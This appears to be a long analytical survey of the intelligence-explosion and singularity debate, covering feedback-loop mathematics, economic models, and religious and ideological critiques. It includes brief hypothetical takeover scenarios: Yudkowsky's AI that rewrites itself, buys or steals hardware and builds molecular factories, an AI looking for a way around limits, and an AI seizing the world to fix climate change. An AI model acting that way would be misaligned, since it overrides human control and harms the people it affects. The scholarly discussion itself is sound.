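Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, agreed that P is probably not equal to NP, but replied that an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, not that it have such a method. Humans cannot solve large NP-complete problems exactly either. Delivery companies use routes that are good enough, and a machine could find better ones, or find them sooner, without finding a provably shortest route. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott accepted this reply.

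McDermott also argued that even a method people can improve may not be improvable enough to get from human level to superintelligence. Chalmers answered that he needed extendibility only for the second premise, where a small improvement is enough to pass the human level. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to find new methods of their own. This answers McDermott, but it makes the third premise depend entirely on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers thought the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on that thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 published responses to his paper had focused on it.

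### When a chain reaction sustains itself

Yudkowsky's strong claim gives the loop a numerical threshold. Let k be the average number of further improvements, of similar size, that each improvement triggers. One initial improvement leads to k more in the next round, k² in the round after that, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

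| k | Improvements in round 10 | Improvements in round 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.70 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 13,781 | no limit |

The size of the improvements matters as well as their number. If every improvement triggers two more that are each a tenth as large, together they add only 0.2 times the original gain, and the chain soon dies out.

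Near the threshold, a small error in k makes a huge difference to the total. If k is known only to lie between 0.9 and 1, the total could be anything from ten to unlimited. Watching the first few rounds would not help much, because chains with k = 0.99 and k = 1.01 are still fairly close after ten rounds.

AI could make research much faster even if each chain of improvements dies out instead of exploding. If human researchers make one improvement a month, and each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 more (k = 0.9), progress eventually settles at ten improvements a month. It fades away if the humans stop.

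Because k is an average, a chain may also die out by bad luck when k is above 1. Suppose that each improvement has a 55 per cent chance of triggering two more and a 45 per cent chance of triggering none, so that k is 1.1. A chain started by a single improvement dies out about 82 per cent of the time. If ten independent improvements start chains, the chance that all of them die out falls to about 13 per cent. A large laboratory that tries many ideas would therefore depend much less on luck than a lone inventor.

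In a nuclear reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The size of k decides whether the reaction continues, but not how quickly. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explained this with the first human-made reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Its k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

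About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of the fragments of split atoms. Without these late neutrons, k was 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, long enough for about 14 doublings. At the faster rate, they would have taken about 1.4 seconds.

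An AI system could also make some improvements much sooner than others. It could rewrite its own software or rent more computers almost at once, whereas a new chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky expects an explosion if the quick improvements alone keep k above 1, but the same value of k gives a much slower rise if the loop depends on new factories.

Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, and he drew out the last control rod a little at a time. Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands thinking well enough to make a comparable calculation for AI, and hopes only to learn whether k would be below 1, slightly above it or far above it. He also warns against reading the reactor as an argument by analogy. An AI system, unlike uranium, might look for a way around whatever was slowing it down.

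Yudkowsky also gives the strongest argument for a low k. In many search problems, a linear gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power. If an AI system puts work w into improving itself, its return may therefore be only log w. Using natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work return 6.908 units. Reinvesting those units raises the return to 6.915, and further reinvestment adds practically nothing. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle".

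Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence against this. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, one might expect the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* to have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. He describes this summary as "incredibly oversimplified". It also suggests only that better brains were not exponentially harder for natural selection to reach. Brains do not design their successors in natural selection, so the comparison cannot show how good a slightly better brain would be at designing the next one.

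### An explosion of speed

A machine can become faster without becoming more intelligent. Chalmers therefore separates the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which the same minds simply run faster and faster. Yudkowsky gave a short version of the speed argument in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of work as the researchers experience them. Once AI systems as capable as people do the research on ever faster machines, the doublings shorten as they do in the older Wikipedia article's series, except that the first takes two years instead of 18 months. The total is

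2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Yudkowsky wrote in an article that he expected the singularity by 2021. He later marked the article "obsolete", and according to Chalmers he no longer endorses either the date or the argument from hardware trends.

The last few minutes of the four years show what is wrong with the series. After 20 doublings, the researchers think about a million times as fast as they did at the start, and two minutes remain. The next doubling has to happen in one minute. At that speed, a minute feels like two years, which may be plenty of time to design a chip. But someone also has to manufacture and install the chip, and factories do not speed up just because the designers think faster.

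Suppose that the first doubling in speed takes 21 months of thought and three months of manufacturing, and that manufacturing never gets faster. The next three doublings take 13.5, 8.25 and about 5.6 months, and no doubling can take less than three. A million-fold increase in speed would take eight and a half years instead of just under four. That is still extraordinarily fast, but the growth approaches an ordinary exponential, and speed never becomes infinite at any date.

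*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) proves that a quantity growing through a self-improvement loop can reach infinity at a definite date only if the rounds speed up enough. The time each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time, must shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and the gains must add up to more than any finite amount. If the generation time stops shrinking, the quantity stays finite on every date, however large the gain per round. For example, an AI system whose ability starts at 2 and squares itself every month reaches 65,536 after four months, but its ability never becomes infinite. If the system instead gains only one point per round but each round takes half as long as the last, its ability becomes infinite at a definite date.

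Ord thinks generation times probably have a minimum. He sketches an explosion that begins at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI takes over the work, settles into much faster exponential growth once the generation time can fall no further, and finally levels off. While it accelerates, growth would be faster than exponential, and an observer could easily mistake it for growth towards infinity.

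An intelligence explosion does not require a speed explosion. Each system could be 10 per cent more intelligent than the last even if every generation took two years. In Chalmers's most dramatic case, which combines the two explosions, each generation doubles the speed and adds 10 per cent to intelligence. After 20 generations and just under four years, the system thinks a million times as fast and is 6.7 times as intelligent. Speed and intelligence would then go to infinity together if nothing intervened. Chalmers also thinks that, even without much better algorithms, a huge increase in both the speed and the number of AI systems might produce something close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of brilliant people achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It would have to think about 158 million times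 as fast as they did, as well as do the work of hundreds.

### Solomonoff's model

The earliest mathematical treatment of this kind came from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled a community of computer scientists that buys artificial colleagues. Let c be the effective size of the community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending. If R = 1, a year's spending at the initial price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Then

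dc/dt = Rx

The community in turn makes computers cheaper, and a larger community does so faster:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In 1985 computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years. For a community of size 1 to keep up that rate, A must be (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The c² term means that c becomes infinite at a definite date for any positive R. Solomonoff gave the waiting times as 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years, and Sandberg repeats them, but solving the equation gives slightly shorter ones:

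| Spending rate R | Years until c becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.4 |

Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing gets cheaper during the wait. If the price of computing instead kept falling at its old rate no matter how many artificial researchers joined the work, c would grow only exponentially. With R = 0.1, c would have reached 4.3 after 11 years, when it becomes infinite in Solomonoff's model.

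Solomonoff's cost figures were guesses. In 1985 he estimated that hardware as powerful as a brain cost $10 million. At that price, 10,000 such machines, his figure for the whole computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. He expected the price of all 10,000 to fall to $100 million in about 40 years. Spending $10 million a year would then give R = 0.1.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that when one appears in science, it usually means the equations are breaking down. He thought a hundredfold increase in the community was very likely within the 11 years. But in the model with R = 0.1, the increase reaches tenfold only about 14 months before the end and a hundredfold only six weeks before it, when the price of computing has to halve every two weeks. Delays in making and installing chips would be felt well before that, so a hundredfold increase in 11 years depends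 on the least reliable part of the curve. Solomonoff saw that continued price falls were the critical assumption. He wrote that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

### One project or the whole economy

An economy of artificial workers could grow very fast without any of them being smarter than a person. Hanson modelled such an economy in 1998. In Sandberg's account, computers at first complement human workers, which tends to raise demand for skilled labour. Once machines with human abilities are cheap enough, they replace people, and wages fall with the price of computers. Factories can produce machines on demand, whereas human workers take years to grow up, so the economy doubles in months instead of years. Yudkowsky calls this a general economic speed-up and distinguishes it from Good's thesis, because Hanson's equations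 contain no agents smarter than humans and therefore none that invent still smarter agents.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion in writing from late 2008 and in person in 2011. Much of their disagreement was about whether a single project could take off and leave everyone else behind, or whether growth would speed up across the whole economy.

Yudkowsky calls the second view an "intelligence combustion", with k only slightly above 1, and attributes it roughly to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. The world economy is already full of clever agents who reinvest what they gain, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, no single AI system would have much effect compared with more than seven billion people, and its progress would depend far more on everyone else's AI research than on its own self-improvement. As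 AI took over more of the work, growth would rise gradually until the world economy was doubling in somewhere between a month and a year. This is gradual only by comparison, since an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

Yudkowsky replied that the economic record comes from agents who could not improve their own brains. People never invested the gains from farming, science and computers in larger brains or faster neurons. An AI system could improve itself, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than anything in economic history. In his scenario, the first system to get sustained returns from improving itself rewrites its software and buys or steals more hardware. It becomes clever enough to solve hard scientific problems, such as predicting protein structures, and uses custom proteins to build its own molecular factories.

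In that scenario, protein structure prediction seemed to require a self-improving superhuman mind, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program designed by human researchers, largely solved it in 2020. This makes the order of events in such stories hard to trust, though it does not refute the mechanism. By the time a self-improving system arrives, other people may already have many of the tools that were supposed to give it a decisive lead.

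The chain-reaction condition makes the dispute more exact. Suppose each improvement a project makes leads to 0.3 further improvements through its own research and 0.75 through the rest of the economy, for instance when a chipmaker uses the better AI to design better chips. Together they give k = 1.05, so the economy as a whole takes off. If the project kept its improvements to itself, each initial improvement would lead to a total of only about 1.4, including itself. Hanson's view fits numbers like these. Yudkowsky's requires k to be above 1 inside the project alone, in which case the project may not need the rest of the economy until it has improved a great deal.

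Both can be right about different parts of AI development. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. A company could run the software loop largely within its own data centres. The production loop needs factories and their suppliers, so a company would find it much harder to run alone. So whether one project could take off alone depends mainly on how much better software can improve AI on a fixed stock of chips.

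### If intelligence is not one quantity

In all these arguments, minds are more or less intelligent, as if every mind had a place on one scale. Some psychologists find a general factor behind people's scores on different mental tests, but others regard it as a statistical artefact. Even if it is real in humans, it might not exist in machines. A system that writes excellent programs could be hopeless at judging whether a person is lying.

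Chalmers restates the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires an ability G such that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. It also requires an ability H that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. For example, G could be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can build a better programmer than themselves, and better programmers can build better programmers still, then G explodes and H rises too.

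The link can be indirect. In Chalmers's example, skill at design probably does not make a system happy, but it might help the system create happy ones. Chalmers thinks there will be enough such links to make an explosion interesting, but accepts that their extent is an open question. His version answers the objection that there is no such thing as intelligence, but it requires a separate argument for each ability. Evidence that AI is improving at programming, for example, supports an explosion in chip design better than one in diplomacy.

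The choice of scale is a further difficulty, even for one ability. Ord uses the example of chess, where players' ratings rise roughly in a straight line as programs improve. The rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when measured by strength. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that returns are diminishing may be true on one scale and false on the other. The threshold for reaching infinity depends less on the scale, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

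But some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a program makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its tasks, it completes about 100 between failures. At 0.1 per cent it completes about 1,000, and if it stops making mistakes altogether, the number becomes infinite. On a graph this would look like a singularity, though the program has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ord similarly points out that a system could have an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks and still lack creativity, or the ability to learn from a few examples, because those tasks do not test for either.

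## The claim that the singularity is a myth and the word should go

Some critics see the singularity as a religious story told in the language of engineering, so they think arguments about growth curves and feedback loops miss the point. The astronomer Martin Rees, whose view Burden and colleagues report, compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to take the faithful up to heaven. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod made the same comparison as a joke, calling the singularity "the rapture for nerds". Scholars and journalists have since made the comparison as a serious criticism, and some conclude that the predictions are probably false.

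### Geraci's comparison with apocalyptic religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, worked out the comparison in the most detail. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) lists three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. Believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live there. Geraci found all three in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In these books, human beings learn slowly, forget quickly and soon die, but technology will create a new world in cyberspace, which people will enter by uploading their minds.

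Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, described further parallels. Ancient apocalyptic writers believed that God had settled the outcome in advance, and Moravec and Kurzweil claim the same certainty by appealing to evolution. The two men also expect something like the resurrection of the dead, with future computers simulating dead people so closely that the copies would be as good as the originals. Geraci later told Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?* that these writers had replaced God with cosmic laws of science.

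The parallels are close, but most of them concern uploading, immortality and resurrection, which are in none of Yudkowsky's three core claims. Someone could agree with Geraci about all of them and still think a machine could design a better machine. The parallel about certainty matters more, because the accelerating change school's strong claim treats progress as following a law.

In 2010 Geraci was mainly interested in the influence of these ideas, "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". He found them in government as well as in science fiction. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a large nanotechnology research programme, which became law in 2003. In 2007 a report by its Joint Economic Committee discussed the singularity. Kurzweil also helped to found Singularity University at a NASA research park in California, with money from Google. It used his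 books as textbooks, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

Geraci found less influence among people who build robots. About 30 per cent of the hobbyists who answered his survey had read at least one of the books, but he had recruited them partly through a robotics website, so they may have been unusually keen readers. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Funding and fame therefore show that the ideas appealed to politicians and investors, but they are weak evidence that the people closest to the technology were convinced.

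Geraci also compared the West with Japan, where Shinto priests blessed some early factory robots and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. He argued that religion in Japan encouraged people to accept robots as part of the existing world, without promising escape from it. This comparison could support a stronger criticism than the parallels do. If people's expectations of intelligent machines depend on their religious background, something other than evidence about machines is shaping them. Geraci admitted that the study of Japan had only begun and needed much more data.

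By 2018, Geraci was willing to argue, in *Engineering Prophecies*, that the religious parallels "call into question" the likelihood of godlike machines and immortal robot bodies, because "no apocalyptic vision of the future has yet come true". He conceded that Moravec and Kurzweil had better evidence than a prophet's dream, since anyone can measure progress in computing.

That concession weakens the argument considerably. Religious prophecies of the end of the world have all failed, while forecasts about computers have a mixed record. Kurzweil, for example, was right about chess and late on the price of computing. Geraci groups the singularity with the prophecies because of what its believers hope for, but a forecast's reliability depends more on how the forecaster arrived at it. Geraci also wrote that Moravec's vision looked little closer in 2018 than in the 1980s, and used Google's automatic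 email replies to show how far AI still had to go. This is still a fair judgement of uploading but not of machine intelligence, since METR now measures models on tasks that take skilled people many hours.

### Horgan's argument from the brain

The science journalist John Horgan combined the religious comparison with a scientific objection in a 2008 essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. According to *Waiting for the Rapture*, the issue's introduction, the editors mostly chose contributors who had not already taken sides. Geraci writes that most contributors thought a computer could in principle equal the brain, but that this was centuries away.

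*The Singularity and the Neural Code*, Scientific American's updated version of Horgan's essay, begins with a calculation that many believers in the singularity use. If the brain has a quadrillion connections and each handles ten electrical pulses a second, it performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, which some supercomputers already exceed. Horgan replied that nobody knows the neural code, the system that turns these pulses into thoughts and memories. In the simplest proposal, only the number of pulses matters, so the patterns 010101 and 100011 mean the same thing. If the timing matters too, they can mean different things, and six time slots can carry 64 different messages instead of seven.

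The biologist Steven Rose, whom Horgan quotes, thinks that chemical processes also carry information and that the brain's true power may be many orders of magnitude greater. In the formula Kurzweil published in 2005, however, a brain a thousand times more powerful delays the date when $1,000 buys equivalent hardware by less than nine years. The lack of a neural code is a more serious problem for his forecast, because people could have fast enough hardware and still not know what program to run on it.

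Rose also imagined a "cerebroscope" that records everything happening in his brain as he watches a red bus. A scientist could not work out from the recording what he felt, because his response depends on his whole history, including the time a bus nearly ran him over as a child. Horgan concluded that nobody could extract a mind from a brain and transfer it to another medium. But copying something does not always require understanding it, since a person can copy a book in a language they cannot read. If Rose's history survives in the physical structure of his brain, a detailed enough copy would include it, although nobody knows how much detail that would take.

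Horgan's objection is therefore strongest against uploading and against Chalmers's hope of reaching human-level AI by simulating a brain. It does not apply to AI that works differently from a brain. Yudkowsky told Horgan in the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he did not expect the first strong AI to come from neuroscience, any more than he would have expected the first aeroplanes to look like birds. Today's language models, which surprised Horgan, support Yudkowsky's view because their developers did not need to solve the neural code.

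In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls treating the singularity as a joke when he debated Kurzweil in 2008. He now takes it seriously because of ChatGPT and because the billionaires who talk about it have become close to President Trump. But he stands by his earlier description of it as an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy, and points out that medicine has made no breakthrough against cancer or mental illness since the debate. Slow progress in medicine counts against the idea that all technology accelerates together. It is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which could begin in software long before it affected medicine.

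### Ideology and money

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres look for the origins of these ideas in politics as well as religion. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The aims of these movements include enhancing human beings, settling space, thinking more clearly, making charity more effective and looking after the distant future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises their argument that the values behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from the 20th-century eugenics movement. They say that prejudices such as racism and ableism therefore persist among people building AGI, and that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while their makers talk of "benefiting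 humanity".

Gebru and Torres's practical conclusion does not depend on this history. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because people can develop safety procedures for those. An engineer who designs a bridge knows roughly what will cross it and can test it for that load. Nobody can list all the conditions to test for in a system that is supposed to do everything. This is a good argument about what people should build, and it would still apply if an intelligence explosion were possible.

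Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders may not notice, such as that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. Torres and Gebru put Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, in the same group as the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying it will cost lives. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, and that whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years. The label does not reliably distinguish people who expect a catastrophe from people who do not. Torres, in a passage Brennan quotes, writes that if technology continues to develop at its present rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly a matter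 of "when rather than if".

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, criticises the same group of ideas in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. In the interview *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), he said that technology billionaires have "almost a religious faith about how the world works", which persuades them that whatever makes them richer is also good for humanity. He traced the ideas to eugenics, Christian expectations of a thousand-year paradise, and bad readings of science fiction. The book also covers people other than Kurzweil's followers. According to *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), it opens with Yudkowsky, whose hopes for humanity include perfect health and immortality.

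The singularity's connection with money and government is older than the current boom. Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life* describes a meeting about 20 years ago where amateur enthusiasts mixed with dot-com millionaires, senior military-industrial figures and the occasional congressman.

Becker also argues from physics. He says that if energy use kept growing by 3 per cent a year, people would use all the energy on Earth in a couple of hundred years and the Sun's whole output about a thousand years later. He is roughly right. Starting from about 20 terawatts today, energy use would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth after about 300 years and the Sun's whole output after a little over 1,000. This rules out endless growth. But over the next 30 years, the same growth would multiply energy use only 2.4 times, and Yudkowsky's strong claim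 already includes eventual physical limits on an intelligence explosion.

Becker's most persuasive example is climate change. Sam Altman has suggested building a superintelligence and asking it for three things that would solve the problem. Becker replies that people already have most of the technology they need, and that the obstacle is political persuasion. He argues that a superintelligence could solve climate change quickly only by taking over the world, which nobody should want. This is a strong objection to promises of abundance, though in making it Becker grants for the sake of argument that superintelligence might exist. He is sure that it won't arrive within the four years Altman suggested, but that forecast needs the same kind of evidence as Altman's.

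*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a conference paper by the artist and researcher Dejan Grba, brings many of these criticisms together. It traces AI speculation to science fiction, religious longing, poor scholarship and business interests. Grba notes that leading AI companies warn of dangers to human survival while arguing that only companies with strong internal controls should have licences to build AGI. Such rules would protect the leading companies from competition. The paper also mentions the fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor and prominent effective altruist, but that conviction is not evidence about whether machines can improve themselves.

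Two of Grba's objections concern the predictions. The first is that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to measure progress towards superintelligence. The second is that the arrival of superintelligence would be a unique event, so forecasters cannot check their methods against earlier cases. Chalmers's version of the argument avoids part of the first problem by replacing intelligence with specific abilities. The second problem is a good reason to distrust exact dates, but it is also a reason to distrust anyone who is certain that superintelligence will never arrive.

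Grba also borrows a test from another writer, which is to replace "superintelligence" with "magic" and see whether the meaning changes. In many stories about the future, it does not. Altman's three requests fail the test because a genie could fulfill them equally well. Good's argument passes because it relies on machine design being a task for intelligence, and there is no reason to expect a merely magical machine to design better ones.

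Grba also defines the singularity as a merger of human and machine intelligence that turns out to be benevolent. This fits Kurzweil but not Vinge, whom Grba names as one of the idea's main authors. Vinge's 1993 essay warned that the singularity might lead to the physical extinction of the human race. Including a good outcome in the definition makes the idea look more like a promise of salvation than it does in much of the literature.

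### From the believers to the belief

In the 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that set out the three schools, Yudkowsky complained about a "dreaded fourth meaning" of the singularity, which he called Apocalyptism. People who use the word this way say that some crazy nerds expect "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing" to happen, and they call this "geek religion". He wanted a thesis to have premises and a conclusion, and Apocalyptism has neither. He made a similar complaint about an old definition of the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, because nothing follows from defining such a moment.

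This is a fair reply to people who dismiss the idea after reading a headline, but not to Geraci, who says exactly which beliefs he means and where they appear. Geraci and the other critics still have to explain how facts about believers could show that a belief is false. When Horgan asked why it was wrong to call the singularity an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". Some people would be escapist whether or not a self-improving AI would find enough further improvements to keep going, so their escapism is weak evidence either way.

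Suppose a reader gives the intelligence explosion a 10 per cent chance, then learns that several brilliant people firmly believe in it. If such people are three times as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false, the reader should raise the estimate to 25 per cent. Now suppose Geraci convinces the reader that the hope of escaping death would have produced the same belief almost regardless of the facts, so that the chance of brilliant people believing it is 90 per cent if it is true and 80 per cent if it is false. Their belief then raises the estimate only to about 11 per cent. Geraci has removed nearly all the support that came from the believers' testimony, but he has given the reader no reason to go below 10 per cent. That would require evidence that is more likely if the claim is false, such as research becoming steadily harder as AI improves.

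People who own shares in an AI company also have a financial reason to say the singularity is near, whether or not it is. Enthusiasm, crowded conferences and large investments are therefore weak evidence that it is.

The soundness of an argument with stated premises does not depend on who makes it, but the critics' suspicion about motives is more damaging to arguments for an explosion that rely on numbers people can only guess. Someone who longs for an explosion could easily guess that each improvement leads to 1.1 further improvements rather than 0.9, without noticing the bias. Predicted dates invite the same suspicion. Kurzweil was 77 when Horgan wrote about him in 2025, and would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity. People also produce more arguments for what they want than against it, so the number of arguments on one side is a poor guide to their strength.

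Chalmers suggested in 2010 that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off, and he called their resistance a shame because the idea was so important. If he was right, the religious associations did harm by attracting people who wanted to believe and discouraging the researchers best able to find mistakes in the arguments.

### How researchers dropped the word

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel of leading researchers, which met at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the chairs' interim report from that August, reported "overall skepticism" among the panel about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely.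 Some members nevertheless wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different versions of it, so that researchers could judge how likely each one was.

The report gives no votes or probabilities, and describes a field whose members found progress rather disappointing. About five years later, Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, told an audience that many AI researchers had changed their minds. Computers were finally starting to see and hear, thanks to neural networks whose success many specialists had not expected. Selman still listed common sense as an unsolved problem. His example was a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table because "it was made of Styrofoam". A reader has to know that Styrofoam is weak to see that "it" means the table. Today's language models handle such sentences easily.

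The panel's scepticism is good evidence of what leading researchers thought in 2009, before the technology behind today's AI had proved itself. Thorstad described the panel as recent in a 2024 article, perhaps because he was citing a 2012 reprint.

The Singularity Institute gave up its name for more ordinary reasons. In December 2012 it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and agreed to change its own name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. Most of the money went into a separate fund for a research team, according to the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). On 30 January 2013 the institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Burden and colleagues date the change to 2012, when the institute agreed to it.

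In the announcement, MIRI (2013) said researchers had told it they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". It deliberately chose a vague new name. In a notice about its new website, *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), MIRI described a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. Neither announcement suggests that the institute had given up the idea of an intelligence explosion, and its stated mission stayed the same.

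Yudkowsky later gave an intellectual reason for avoiding the word. He told Horgan that he had stopped using "Singularity" because it had become "a suitcase word with too many mutually incompatible meanings". Bostrom had already chosen more exact terms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that people used the word confusedly in many different senses, most of them irrelevant to his argument, and that it had acquired an almost religious air of technological utopia. Both men wanted to keep the idea of an intelligence explosion without the associations that Geraci had studied.

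### Whether the new names are clearer

Bostrom wrote instead about a "takeoff", and classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to Thorstad, a fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, and a moderate one takes months or years. This classification was an improvement because people who both expect superintelligence can use it to say exactly how they disagree about its speed. Around 2016 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began writing about "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term became popular among forecasters, partly because it leaves open whether the AI is conscious, improves itself or resembles a human mind.

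But a precise term can become vague as more people use it. Bostrom's takeoff begins when AI reaches human level, but when Altman announced in 2025 that "the takeoff has started", he did not say that AI had reached that level. "Recursive self-improvement" has also become vaguer. Altman has applied versions of the term both to researchers who work faster with AI and to AI that improves itself without them, so a headline that it has begun could refer to either.

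AGI is probably the most confusing replacement for "singularity", and critics now treat it much as they once treated the older term. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a company could reach AGI with a video app that made enough money but could not hold a conversation, and a system that matched people at everything would not qualify if its makers gave it away.

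New names therefore helped when someone defined them and other people kept to the definition. Defining the old word can help in the same way. Thorstad kept the term "singularity hypothesis" in his critical article and required any version of the hypothesis to name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this growth will cause a break in human history. The version he disputes concerns the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems. Readers know what he is denying, and someone who expects the accelerating growth but not the break can say which part they reject.

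## What a careful argument does not assume

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon were still at the Singularity Institute in 2012 when they wrote down what they were and were not claiming. Their chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, appeared in a book that printed critics alongside believers. Its table of contents, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, lists Modis's "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", for example, with replies by Vinge and Kurzweil. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that people associated the word "singularity" with several claims that they would not defend. They kept three:

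1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, but a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

The first two claims resemble Chalmers's premises, but he sets aside wars, bans and other defeaters, while a probability has to include them. If governments banned AI research tomorrow, his argument would be no weaker, but Muehlhauser and Salamon's first claim would be much less likely to come true.

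"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" tells no detailed stories about the future. It does not assume that Moore's law will continue, that hardware determines progress in software, that faster computers mean faster thinking, that technological trends are exponential, or that AI progress will speed up rather than slow down. Nor does it assume that AI will run on a conventional type of computer, that it will be conscious or have humanlike thoughts about things, or that early AI systems will sit in one place or work without a body. Some of these assumptions are much easier to give up than others.

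### Hardware and curves

Moore's law is the easiest assumption to drop. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics evidently allows human-level intelligence in a small, cool object, whatever happens to the price of transistors. An end to Moore's law would probably make AI later and more expensive, and Muehlhauser and Salamon list it among the possible causes of delay. But their prediction extends to 2100, which leaves room for a delay of decades.

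Vinge had relied more on hardware. In 1993 he thought it was probably foolish to expect human-equivalent intelligence before computers were as powerful as a brain, and far-fetched that someone might achieve it on weaker machines by accepting slower speeds. In 2010 Chalmers took nearly the opposite view, that software was the biggest bottleneck and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Vinge's view has since held up somewhat better, because the methods behind today's AI worked well only once developers could train very large neural networks on a great many chips. Muehlhauser and Salamon did not need to take a side, but by staying neutral they gave up the easiest way to calculate a date.

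The chapter is less consistent about speed, which it later lists among the advantages that AI would have over people. Signals in human nerve fibres travel at 75 metres a second or less, whereas developers could move a software mind to faster hardware. This does not strictly contradict the earlier claim, which is only that faster computing does not *necessarily* mean faster thought. For example, a program that spends most of its time waiting for a chemical reaction to finish gains little from a faster chip.

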